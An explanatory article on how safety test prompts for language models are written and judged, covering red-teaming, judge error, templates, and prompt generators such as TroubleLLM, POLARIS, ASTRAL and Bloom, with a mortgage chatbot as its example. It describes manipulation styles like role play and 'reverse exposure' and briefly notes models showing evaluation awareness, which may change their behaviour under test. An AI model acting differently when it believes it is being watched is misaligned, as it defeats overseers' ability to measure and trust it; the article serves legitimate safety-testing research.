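# Controllable language models as writers of safety tests, and the failures such tests can miss

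## How safety test prompts are made and judged

Testing a language model for safety means sending it inputs and checking whether the replies are harmful, unfair or otherwise unacceptable. Developers do this before releasing a chatbot and often afterwards. When the tester plays an adversary who wants the system to misbehave, the work is usually called red-teaming. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that the US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces acted as the enemy.

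The model under test is the language model or application being tested for safety. A test prompt is an input that a tester sends it to see whether the reply is safe. The judge decides whether the reply is a failure, and may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model.

A language model takes some text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To write, it picks a word, adds it to the context and repeats.

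### One test, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot in front of mortgage applicants and needs to know whether it discriminates by race. A tester writes an application with an income, a credit score, a loan amount and a name common among white Americans. The chatbot recommends approval. The tester sends the same application again with a name common among Black Americans, and this time the chatbot recommends refusal. The judge compares the two replies and records a failure. Because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, one mismatched pair could be an accident, so the tester runs hundreds of pairs and looks for a gap that persists. (Discrimination is unusual in needing two prompts per test. For a request to help with fraud, say, one prompt and one reply are enough.)

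In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on real loan applications, signalling race either outright or through the borrower's name and location. Several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. The disparity was larger for riskier loans, and simple changes to the instructions reduced it. In the paired mortgage prompts of *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), however, a version of Gemma 3 tuned to follow instructions showed no significant gap in approvals between typically Black and typically white names. The untuned version approved every application regardless of credit risk, so it would pass an approval test for discrimination but be useless as a lender. The bank has to test its own chatbot because it can't infer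 the chatbot's behaviour from either study.

The bank also has to decide what counts as a failure, and it can't rely on the law for the answer. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact, meaning statistical evidence of unintended bias, to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). In October two organisations sued over the bureau's rollback of fair lending protections (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). A chatbot that ignores race but marks down certain neighbourhoods might fail a test based on disparate impact but pass one based on intent. The bank therefore needs a specification, which is a full written statement of the risks to test, the conditions the prompts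 must meet, and what counts as a failure.

A failure mode is a distinct kind of unsafe behaviour, such as refusing Black applicants whom the chatbot would approve if they were white. Each pair of otherwise identical applications in which the chatbot refuses the Black applicant and approves the white one is one instance of this failure mode. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that lead to a reply judged unsafe, so if 30 of 1,000 prompts do, the rate is 3%. The term comes from adversarial testing, but people also use it when the prompts are ordinary questions.

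### How far to trust the verdict

Human judges are slow, so testers often use a model to judge replies instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for 15 models in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*. Each model gave one reply to each test prompt. InstructGPT then received the prompt, the reply and a question suited to the type of risk, such as whether the reply broke any law when the risk was crime. Its answer was converted to "safe" or "unsafe", and a model's score was the share of its replies judged safe. The researchers chose InstructGPT over ChatGPT because ChatGPT sometimes refused safety-related instructions.

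A judge of this kind makes mistakes, and the mistakes can distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of a failure, $\mathrm{TPR}$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The attack success rate a tester should expect to see is

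$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Judge errors can make one system look safer than another when both fail equally often, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose two systems each fail half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe replies, the measured failure rate is 0.60. If it catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies, the measured failure rate is 0.46.

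The counting rule matters at least as much. Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods but allowed one 392 replies per prompt, any of which could count as a success, and the other only one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another published study. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, the judge and the number of tries.

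### Prompts written by people

The obvious way to get test prompts is to ask people to write them. StereoSet, a collection from 2020, used crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Given a social group, they supplied words that matched a stereotype of it, contradicted the stereotype or were unrelated to it. Other tests in the collection use whole sentences that could follow an opening sentence. The tester doesn't read replies from the model, but compares the probabilities it assigns to the different versions. An ideal model would give the stereotype the higher probability in exactly half the tests.

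Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked samples of these tests for flaws. The title comes from a test meant to measure racial stereotyping, which opens with a fondness for Norwegian salmon (misspelt) and then offers a choice between an exchange student who excels at art and one who excels at football. It is hard to see how a model's preference between the two would measure anything about race. Only 6% of the single-sentence tests in the sample, and none of the two-sentence ones, were free of all the flaws they listed. Those flaws include typos, but ignoring basic errors of language and consistency raises the figures only to 10% and 9%.

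Sun and colleagues also used crowdworkers. Each worker chose one of 14 kinds of risk and wrote a prompt for it, with double pay if the prompt drew an unsafe reply. This produced about 8,900 prompts, which the researchers called high-quality but costly. To get more, they had GPT-3.5 write variations and released 100,000 of the results as SafetyPrompts.

Besides costing money, human testing can harm the testers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers who spend their days playing racists or abusers report guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Its evidence is mostly press accounts, a little research on the testers themselves, and parallels with jobs such as content moderation, and it notes that testers in an Anthropic study felt positively about the work. The harm is real for some people, but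 it is unclear how common it is.

The choice of who writes the test prompts also limits what the prompts cover. Gillespie and colleagues recall that social media companies that first relied on their own staff to spot harmful content often underestimated the harms to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities. They expect in-house AI testers to have similar blind spots. This expectation is based on history rather than measurement, but it is plausible, and a bank should take it seriously if none of its testers has ever been refused a loan.

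### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks. A tester can fill the blank in "The ___ worked as" with "man" and then "woman", and compare what the model under test writes next. A few templates can produce many tests. A collection called HolisticBias combines 26 templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make some 460,000 tests. Templates also suit lending, because an application form is already much like a template. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) used templates with slots for age, race and gender, for decisions including mortgage approval, and measured how much changing the slots affected the probability of a "yes".

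The method known as LM-bias, from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, puts the comparison in general form. Take a context $c_1$ that mentions a man, and swap the gendered word to get $c_2$. The model is locally biased if

$$p(w \mid c_1) \neq p(w \mid c_2),$$

that is, if the swap changes the probabilities of the next word $w$. The size of the bias is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The difficulty is that some associations are fine. A model should expect "doctor" after "surgery", and should not expect it more after "man" than after "woman". Short templates contain too little text to separate the two, so Liang and colleagues added 16,338 contexts from real writing and speech, including Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and the scripts of *Friends*. LM-bias is therefore only partly a template method,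 and its designers were among the critics of templates.

According to *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), templates are also slow to write by hand, cover few of the ways to say a thing, lean towards their writers' own phrasing and can sound unnatural when machine-translated. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh provide the most damaging evidence in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022). They reworded existing templates while keeping the content much the same. In a sentiment test, 13 of 40 rewordings changed whether the model was judged biased, or in which direction. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model linked about 22% of positive traits more strongly to men when the template used "is", 67% when it used "was" and 6% when it used "can be described as". They used RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, so current chatbots may not show differences of the same size.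 Still, a tester who uses only one wording cannot tell how much the result depends on it.

### A large stock, little used

*SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (not the Chinese collection of the same name), found 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. People wrote about half of the datasets by hand, mostly the researchers themselves, and another 18% came from templates. About 79% were in English only, and very few contained natural conversation between a user and a model.

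Developers used few of the open datasets, at least in public. The review covered 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024, of which 16 reported any safety figures. Together, the releases used 14 of the open datasets, and six of those appeared only once. Nine popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models, used 26 datasets, though 17 of those appeared in only one benchmark.

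These counts overstate the neglect a little. Some of the 144 datasets came out after the models did, and 11 of the 16 developers that reported safety figures also used private data. The counts are also two years old. Another reason to leave a dataset unused is that it doesn't fit what needs testing. Of the five open datasets that developers used most, two deal with toxic text and the others with common falsehoods, social bias in question answering, and general attacks, so the bank would learn little about its mortgages from any of them.

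### Asking a model for the prompt

The alternative is to have a language model write prompts to specification. Each word the model generates depends on the text before it, so a requirement in that text shifts the probabilities of every word that follows. If the request is for a question from a nurse with irregular shifts who wants to remortgage, words about overtime and payslips become more likely. Examples can guide the model too. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three handwritten prompts and had it continue the list.

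A model that writes safety tests is a test generator, and a requirement its prompts must meet, such as a keyword, topic or style, is a condition. Controllability is how reliably the prompts meet their conditions. The model's context makes words that meet the conditions more probable but doesn't guarantee them. This is one reason some researchers train a model specially for the job, as with TroubleLLM, while others reward a generator for the failures it provokes. Models were already writing a good deal of test material without special training. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 or later in their review, Röttger and colleagues counted 21 written entirely by models.

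### What a test can miss

The bank could run 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name, ask the chatbot to approve or refuse each one, find no gap in approvals, and still miss something in three different ways.

The bank may have failed to test some cases of a known failure mode. Unequal approval was on its list, but its invented applicants may all have had good credit, and Bowen and colleagues found larger disparities among riskier loans. Testing more pairs of applicants, with a wider range of credit histories, would fix this.

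A known failure mode may also have no test, in which case someone has to write one. The bank's staff might know that a chatbot can approve two people equally and quote them different rates, but never have asked it for a rate. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) used paired prompts that stated the applicant's race and found that the recommended interest rate differed in 23% of cases, even with fuller details about the applicant.

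The remaining possibility is an unknown failure, one that no one had named when the tests were designed. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that process mortgages, includes a question about which deposits on a bank statement could be of foreign origin. Ordinary models flagged deposits from non-English names more often than deposits from English names, by an average of 58 percentage points. An agent built for the task cut the gap to 33 points. If the test designers had thought only about decisions on applications, another 100,000 approve-or-refuse pairs would not have revealed this gap. Once somebody names the failure, it is easy to write a test for it.

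Testers can run only a limited number of tests. A bank that can run 1,000 could use them all on a few named risks, called focused testing, and have a good chance of catching even rare instances of those risks. Or it could spread them over everything a customer might say, which gives it some chance of finding a failure nobody had named but leaves only a handful of prompts for any one risk.

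## The case for training a model to write controlled tests

In February 2024, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong proposed training a language model to write safety test prompts that meet chosen conditions. They called it TroubleLLM and presented it as the first model built for this purpose. They argue that a company that sets up a finance or health assistant usually instructs it to turn away questions about anything else. If a tester asks the finance assistant for a racist joke, it replies that it can only help with money. The tester counts this as a safe reply but has learned nothing about how the assistant treats borrowers. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of a finance assistant have to be about finance.

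People and templates can also supply prompts about finance, but Xu and colleagues considered human writing too laborious and templates too crude and repetitive. They wanted a model that would write natural prompts with little human effort and let the tester choose each prompt's topic. By their own measurements, TroubleLLM beat the existing methods on both quality and control.

### Do generic tests reach a specialised assistant?

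The argument depends on assistants refusing off-topic questions, and some do this much better than others. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed each model to act as one of 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, then asked it 3,351 factual questions on unrelated subjects. GPT-5 refused 98.38% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.14%. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused only 25.47%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 7.90%.

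At these rates, the bank's mortgage chatbot would answer about 16 of 1,000 off-topic prompts if it were built on GPT-5, and about 921 if it were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. (These rates come from harmless questions, so a model might refuse more of the prompts in a typical safety test.) Xu and colleagues' premise holds for the best models of 2025 but not for some of the small ones. If the bank picked a small model to save money, generic prompts would at least show that its chatbot doesn't stick to mortgages.

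Some evidence also suggests that general safety tools overlook industry-specific risks. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, argue that most red-teaming benchmarks ignore the domain and so miss failures specific to banking, finance and insurance. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, measured a related gap at Bloomberg. They tested four guardrails, programs that flag unsafe text, on 5,898 unsafe inputs from four red-teaming events on financial question-answering systems. With their default settings, the guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of these inputs. They usually caught questions about violence or racial discrimination, but almost all of them missed a user asking whether to buy a particular fund today, which matters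 to a firm that has to stay impartial. When the researchers added the financial risks to the guardrails' instructions, only one guardrail improved much, and it then also flagged about a third of ordinary business questions.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested filters rather than test prompts, and they left out consumer lending. But filters and tests both start from a list of risks, and a list written for the general public can omit many of a bank's concerns. Their data also slightly supports using machine-written tests. Only 10 of the unsafe inputs concerned discrimination, partly because the events didn't target it and partly because participants were reluctant to try it. A tester with a generator can produce a thousand such prompts without thinking up any of them.

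Healthcare allows a more direct comparison between general and specialised tests. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Microsoft model with a version of it tuned for clinical work. Both refused nearly all the unsafe prompts in a general test. On prompts written from a doctor's point of view, the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.46 for the original and 1.99 for the clinical version. Corbeil and colleagues consider the change minor, because replies only start to break the policy at 3. The clinical version also complied more often with a general collection of attacks. Still, the medical prompts revealed a shift that the simpler general test missed.

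The same researchers could not find questions from patients in any existing dataset, so they asked GPT-4o for 100 on each of five kinds of risk and kept 466 after discarding the weak ones. GPT-4o had no special training for this, so a tester can accept Xu and colleagues' argument that specialised tests are needed and still doubt that writing them takes a specially trained model.

### Three conditions, and the bank's chatbot

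TroubleLLM accepts three kinds of condition: a keyword, a topic and a style of manipulation.

A keyword is a word that the prompt must contain. The bank could take its keywords from fair lending law. Federal law bans credit discrimination based on religion, among other grounds, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes, so a tester might choose "mosque". The generator could then write a question from a customer who gets a small allowance as treasurer of a mosque and wants to know whether it counts as income. The chatbot should treat it like an allowance from any other charity.

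The keyword controls what the prompt mentions, but not what counts as a bad reply. Suppose the chatbot gives the right answer in a tone that puts the customer off applying. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, which implements the ban, also covers discouraging people from applying. However, the April 2026 rule on disparate impact narrowed the discouragement provision to focus on statements of intent to discriminate, rather than statements that merely create a negative impression. If the bank still wants to count the off-putting reply as a failure, it has to include that in its specification.

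A topic is a kind of risk, such as privacy, and the tester conveys it with an example. The bank's tester could show the generator a prompt in which someone asks for a stranger's account balance. The generator would write another prompt about financial privacy, perhaps from a man asking whether his brother's mortgage was approved, and the chatbot would fail if it told him.

A style of manipulation is a way of phrasing a request that makes a bad reply more likely. The tester also conveys the style by example. One style hides a prejudice inside a reasonable-sounding question. The example might ask how the bank could teach people from a certain district to pay on time. The generator could apply the same style to another subject by asking how staff should help older customers who can't be trusted with a long loan. The chatbot fails if it gives advice as though the premise were true.

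It is easy to check whether a prompt contains a keyword. A topic or a manipulation runs through the whole prompt, and is easier to show than to define. Xu and colleagues therefore treat these two conditions as text style transfer, the task of changing the style of a text while keeping its content. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) expresses the task as learning the probability

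$$p(t' \mid s, t),$$

where $t$ is the original text, $s$ is the style wanted and $t'$ is the new text. The result has to show the new style, keep the old content and read as if a person wrote it.

Researchers in this area use the word "style" broadly enough that a topic can count as one. Riley, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *TextSETTR*, define style as whatever attributes a user wants to change and content as whatever the user wants to keep. Their system also learns a style from examples, and still worked reasonably well with four for each style. However, style transfer normally starts from a text whose content must be kept, while the bank wants a new prompt with different content but the same risk or trick as its example, which is closer to ordinary writing with a condition attached.

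The difference matters because a model can copy the wrong part of an example. Riley and colleagues point out that their system may treat the topic as part of the style. This does no harm when the tester asks for a topic, but a tester who asks for a manipulation could get fifty prompts about districts and none about age.

### Training the generator

To learn this job, a model needs many examples of a condition paired with a prompt that meets it. Xu and colleagues built their pairs from SafetyPrompts, the machine-written collection from Sun and colleagues. It suits the purpose because its makers sorted every prompt under one of 13 headings. Seven are topics, such as mental health or crime, with 10,000 prompts each. The other six are styles of manipulation, with 5,000 each. They include role play, where the user gives the model a character to play, and "reverse exposure", where the user asks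 for a list of bad things, supposedly to avoid them. A word from a prompt can serve as its keyword, and another prompt under the same heading can serve as the example of its topic or manipulation.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open family of language models, on these pairs. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. *BLOOM* (2022) describes the largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters and learned from text in 46 natural languages.

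Adjusting all 7 billion parameters would take a lot of memory, so Xu and colleagues used the shortcut from *LoRA* (2021). A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ has 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and memory use by a factor of three, with results about as good as full training.

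Pairs teach the generator to write prompts that fit their conditions. They don't teach it which of those prompts are good at exposing failures. For this, Xu and colleagues added a ranking, which works as follows for each condition:

1. Take several prompts written for the condition.
2. Send each one to BELLE, a fairly weak Chinese chatbot, and to ChatGPT.
3. Measure how similar BELLE's reply is to ChatGPT's, which serves as the reference for a good reply.
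4. Rank the prompts, with the lowest similarity at the top.

The idea is that if BELLE's reply is far from ChatGPT's, the prompt has probably caused BELLE to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues' safety leaderboard gives some support for this choice of models, with ChatGPT scoring 98.37 out of 100 and BELLE 86.14. The method is also cheap because it needs no human judge.

### The losses

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. TroubleLLM uses two losses of the same form as those in *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a method for training chatbots to give replies that people prefer. Yuan and colleagues wanted a simpler method than PPO, the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. RRHF needs only one or two models running during training, compared with four for PPO.

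Both losses depend on how likely the generator is to write a given prompt. Let $x$ be the condition and $y_i$ one of the prompts written for it. In Yuan and colleagues' form, the score of the prompt is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_t \log P(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\lVert y_i \rVert}.$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the word in position $t$, $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it, and $\lVert y_i \rVert$ is the length of the prompt. (Strictly, models work with pieces of words.) The score is the average log-probability per word. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the generator is to write the prompt. Dividing by the length stops prompts from scoring badly just because they are long.

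Now give each prompt a value $r_i$ that says how good it is. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j).$$

The sum covers every pair in which prompt $j$ is better than prompt $i$. A pair adds nothing if the generator already assigns the better prompt a higher likelihood. Otherwise, it adds the difference between the prompts' scores, which training reduces.

The fine-tuning loss looks only at the best prompt, the one with the highest $r$. Call its index $i'$:

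$$i' = \arg\max_i r_i, \qquad L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_{i',t} \mid x, y_{i',<t}).$$

This loss falls as the generator becomes more likely to write the best prompt word for word. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two,

$$L = a\,L_{\text{rank}} + b\,L_{\text{ft}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how much each one counts. Yuan and colleagues just added theirs together, after finding in early trials that multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 gave worse results.

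A generator that keeps training on the top-ranked prompts could write the same few over and over. To add variety, Xu and colleagues also trained TroubleLLM to continue a text from its opening. Different openings lead to different prompts, so this training should widen the range of prompts the generator writes.

### The formulas run backwards

Xu and colleagues' formulas contradict their description of the ranking. They write that they prefer the prompt with the lowest similarity between the two replies, but they define $r$ as the similarity, and the printed losses favour the prompt with the highest $r$. Taken literally, the formulas train the generator to write prompts that BELLE and ChatGPT answer similarly.

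An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose there are three prompts for one condition:

| Prompt | Similarity of the replies | Generator's score $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.2 | −2.0 |

The method is meant to favor C, where the replies differ most, but the generator is currently most likely to write A. With $r$ as the similarity, A ranks as the best prompt and C as the worst. The generator's probabilities already follow that order, so the ranking loss is zero. The fine-tuning loss then makes A even more likely.

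The method does what Xu and colleagues describe only if $r$ is read in reverse, for example as 1 minus the similarity. C then has the highest value, at 0.8, and A the lowest, at 0.1. All three pairs are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.0. Training will make C more likely and A less likely, and the fine-tuning loss will train the model to copy C.

This is probably a notation error. In RRHF, $r$ is a reward, so higher is better, and replacing it with a similarity without changing the sign would produce this mistake. Anyone rebuilding TroubleLLM from the printed formulas would need to correct the sign first.

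### What the ranking rewards

Even when sorted in the right direction, the ranking favours prompts on which two chatbots disagree, and disagreement is only loosely related to danger. BELLE replies safely to most prompts of this kind, but its reply can still differ from ChatGPT's because it is vague or gets a sum wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes several versions of BELLE and reports that the model was still poor at maths after two million training examples. Suppose two prompts ask about the mosque treasurer's allowance, and one of them also asks for the monthly repayment on a loan. If BELLE gets the repayment wrong, that prompt would move up the ranking for a reason unrelated to religion.

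Ranking prompts by disagreement also misses failures that both chatbots share. Sun and colleagues show ChatGPT going along with a question that assumed a link between migrants and crime. If BELLE does the same, the two replies look alike and the prompt ranks low, even though both replies are failures. This is more likely with the versions of BELLE that Ji and colleagues describe, because they learned to follow instructions from data that ChatGPT generated. They also started from Bloomz, a close relative of the model behind TroubleLLM. If Xu and colleagues used one of these versions, their weak chatbot had ties to both ChatGPT and TroubleLLM, which made it a poor choice for finding mistakes that all three share.

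A different reference model, or several, would help with this. It would also help to replace BELLE with the model under test. A prompt that trips up a small chatbot from 2023 may do nothing to the one the bank is about to release, and TroubleLLM's ranking gives no information about that. (GPT-Red, a newer red-teaming model from OpenAI, works on the replies of the GPT models it attacks.)

The prompts available for ranking also limit what TroubleLLM can learn. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained with their losses performs about as well as the best of the samples it learned from. In one of their experiments, picking the best of four replies gave an average reward of −0.97, and the trained models scored −1.03 and −0.96. If the same holds for test prompts, TroubleLLM learns to match the best prompts in its training data more reliably, but the training does little to help it write better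 ones.

### What the training data leaves out

The 13 headings in SafetyPrompts cover what Sun and colleagues thought could go wrong with chatbots in general, and none is about lending. They withheld the prompts under a fourteenth heading, politically sensitive topics. Most of the released prompts are a sentence or two long, and the researchers left multi-turn conversations for future work. But a mortgage customer might talk to a bank's chatbot for half an hour and reveal a pregnancy or a foreign bank account partway through.

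TroubleLLM takes its topics and manipulations from examples, so a tester can at least try to go beyond the 13 headings. The bank could give it a prompt about foreign deposits on a bank statement and ask for more like it. After training on 13 kinds of example, the generator may be able to imitate a new kind, or it may go back to producing the kinds it was trained on. The bank would have to read a sample of the output to find out.

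## The case for putting the control in a written specification

Xu and colleagues build the control into the generator by training it on thousands of examples. Other researchers put the control in a document that describes what to test, and give it to an ordinary language model as instructions, without changing the model's parameters. The bank's document could be two pages long and list the kinds of applicant, the loans on offer, the questions customers ask and the replies that count as failures. Any capable model could then write the prompts from it.

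People who favour written specifications like being able to trace a failed test to the line it came from and to change the document easily. When the CFPB narrowed its discouragement provision, a bank with a written specification could edit a sentence, while a bank with a trained generator might have needed new examples and more training. Two teams that run the same specification on two chatbots can also compare their results.

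The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists public benchmarks for several common risks but none for bias in decisions, because each use has its own definition of fairness. This gives testers a reason to write their own tests.

### From a policy to a prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, take traceability the furthest. Their system, POLARIS, borrows from software engineering, where testers often derive tests from a description of what a program should do. It splits a policy into single prohibitions and has a language model rewrite each one as a logical rule:

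$$\forall x, y, \dots : P(x, y, \dots) \Rightarrow \text{Violation}(R_i).$$

In words, whenever some $x$ and $y$ meet the conditions $P$, clause $R_i$ is violated. Suppose the bank's clause is that the chatbot must not reveal a customer's application to anyone else. Then $x$ is the person asking, $y$ is the customer, and $P$ is the condition that they are different people and the chatbot tells $x$ about $y$'s application. POLARIS links the people, objects and actions from all the rules into a network, follows random paths through it to find combinations, and has a general model write each path up as a prompt.

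Lu and colleagues ran POLARIS on 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations, and got at least one prompt for every clause. Generating 28,660 prompts cost about $70, so retesting after a policy changes is cheap. When they skipped the logic and gave a model the raw policy text, the share of prompts that fitted the policy fell only from 92.9% to 88.9%. Most of the control therefore came from the plain text, which suits an organization such as a bank that has a written policy but no staff trained in logic.

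A well-behaved general model may refuse to write harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 for their main experiments.

### A grid of conditions

A specification can also be a set of lists to combine. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version from Google. Developers choose the dimensions, which in the demonstration were the harmful activity, the format of the requested text and the region of the world. A language model suggests values for each dimension, the developers prune the lists and set the mix, and the model writes prompts for the chosen combinations. The developers can then count how often each value appears in the prompts. In the demonstration, five regions, including Micronesia, accounted for 53.4% of all mentions of regions. A team that wanted fewer prompts about Micronesia could change the mix and generate the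 prompts again.

Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, fill in a complete grid. They cross 14 categories of harm, such as financial crime and discrimination, with six writing styles, such as slang and role play, and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert. This gives

$$14 \times 6 \times 5 = 420$$

cells, and three prompts per cell make 1,260 tests. Coverage here means the share of the 420 cells that have a prompt. The generator is GPT-3.5 with instructions, examples and a web search for recent news, and it has no special training.

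Each added dimension multiplies the number of prompts in a grid. Ugarte and colleagues suggest adding language, because a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another, but ten languages would require ten times as many prompts. One remedy they propose is pairwise testing, which covers every combination of two conditions but not every combination of three or more. The smallest pairwise set for the original grid has 84 prompts, because each of the 14 categories must be paired with each of the six styles, and the techniques can be spread over the same prompts.

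| Grid | Cells | Tests at three per cell | Smallest pairwise set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, style, technique | 420 | 1,260 | 84 |
| The same with ten languages | 4,200 | 12,600 | 140 |

Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are met at once, such as when a question is about fraud, is written in slang, and cites an expert.

A cell can also contain a prompt that doesn't test what it should. When Radharapu and colleagues checked 120 of their prompts by hand, they found that 99.2% mentioned the requested activity and 96.7% the region, but only 85.0% asked for the right format. One of ASTRAL's example prompts fills a cell but asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals, which any good chatbot should answer.

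Testers can easily compare conditions when each has the same number of prompts, but they cannot compare them when the prompts are unsorted. In ASTRAL's fullest version, each model received 210 prompts in each style. GPT-3.5 gave replies judged unsafe to 116 of the role-play prompts and only 16 of the slang prompts. For Llama 2, the figures were 4 and 8.

Across seven models, this version of ASTRAL found 1,180 failures, while the same number of prompts from an older dataset called BeaverTails found 602. (The paper gives ASTRAL's total as 1,126, which leaves out the 54 for Llama 2.) The grid may not explain the whole difference. ASTRAL's generator could draw on 20 prompts per category that had already drawn unsafe replies, whereas the BeaverTails prompts were a random sample. GPT-3.5 also judged all the replies. In a trial on 706 replies, it caught about 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged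 2.4% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would flag about 30 of 1,260 safe replies, which is about half of GPT-4's total of 59 failures.

### A described behaviour

Some failures are easier to describe than to break into lists. The bank might worry that its chatbot becomes less helpful over a long conversation once a customer mentions a disability. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios that might bring it out. (It has nothing to do with BLOOM, the language model behind TroubleLLM.) The tester writes a configuration file, called a seed, which contains the description, any example conversations, the choice of models, and settings such as the length of the conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

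1. **Understanding:** a model reads the description and works out what to measure and why.
2. **Ideation:** a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
3. **Rollout:** a model plays the user, and any software tools, in a conversation with the model under test.
4. **Judgment:** a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

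The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom generates new scenarios on every run, so Anthropic asks users to cite the seed with any result they report.

Bloom's developers tested its scores by instructing Claude models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery and an urge to defend inanimate objects, and comparing them with ordinary Claude models. The scores distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as much. The developers also scored 40 conversations by hand. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.86 when Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge and 0.47 when GPT-5 was, though they had refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude's mistakes. This is decent evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, but rare habits that nobody deliberately induced are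 probably harder to find.

A description leaves a lot for the models to decide. In an experiment in Bloom's technical report, different models wrote political questions for the same test. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. The rollout model also affected the results. One of the planted behaviours raised the average score by about 6 points with most models in that role, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. Any capable model can carry out a specification, but two models may get different results from it, so comparisons are only fair if the specification also names the models, as a Bloom seed does.

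Bloom's ordinary mode can't guarantee a change of exactly one word, so it would not suit the bank's paired test for racial discrimination. Another limitation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. Newer Claude models often showed this awareness in Bloom's tests.

Anthropic recommends Bloom for measuring a behaviour someone already has in mind. A separate Anthropic tool, Petri, explores more freely to find new behaviours.

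### Past incidents

A tester who is unsure what to describe can start with what has already gone wrong. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, began with five guides to the risks of AI for children, from three expert organisations, and then searched two public databases of AI incidents for anything the guides had missed. Kong found about 90 relevant incidents, but most fell into categories the experts had already named. Kong says this is because reported incidents tend to be the extreme ones.

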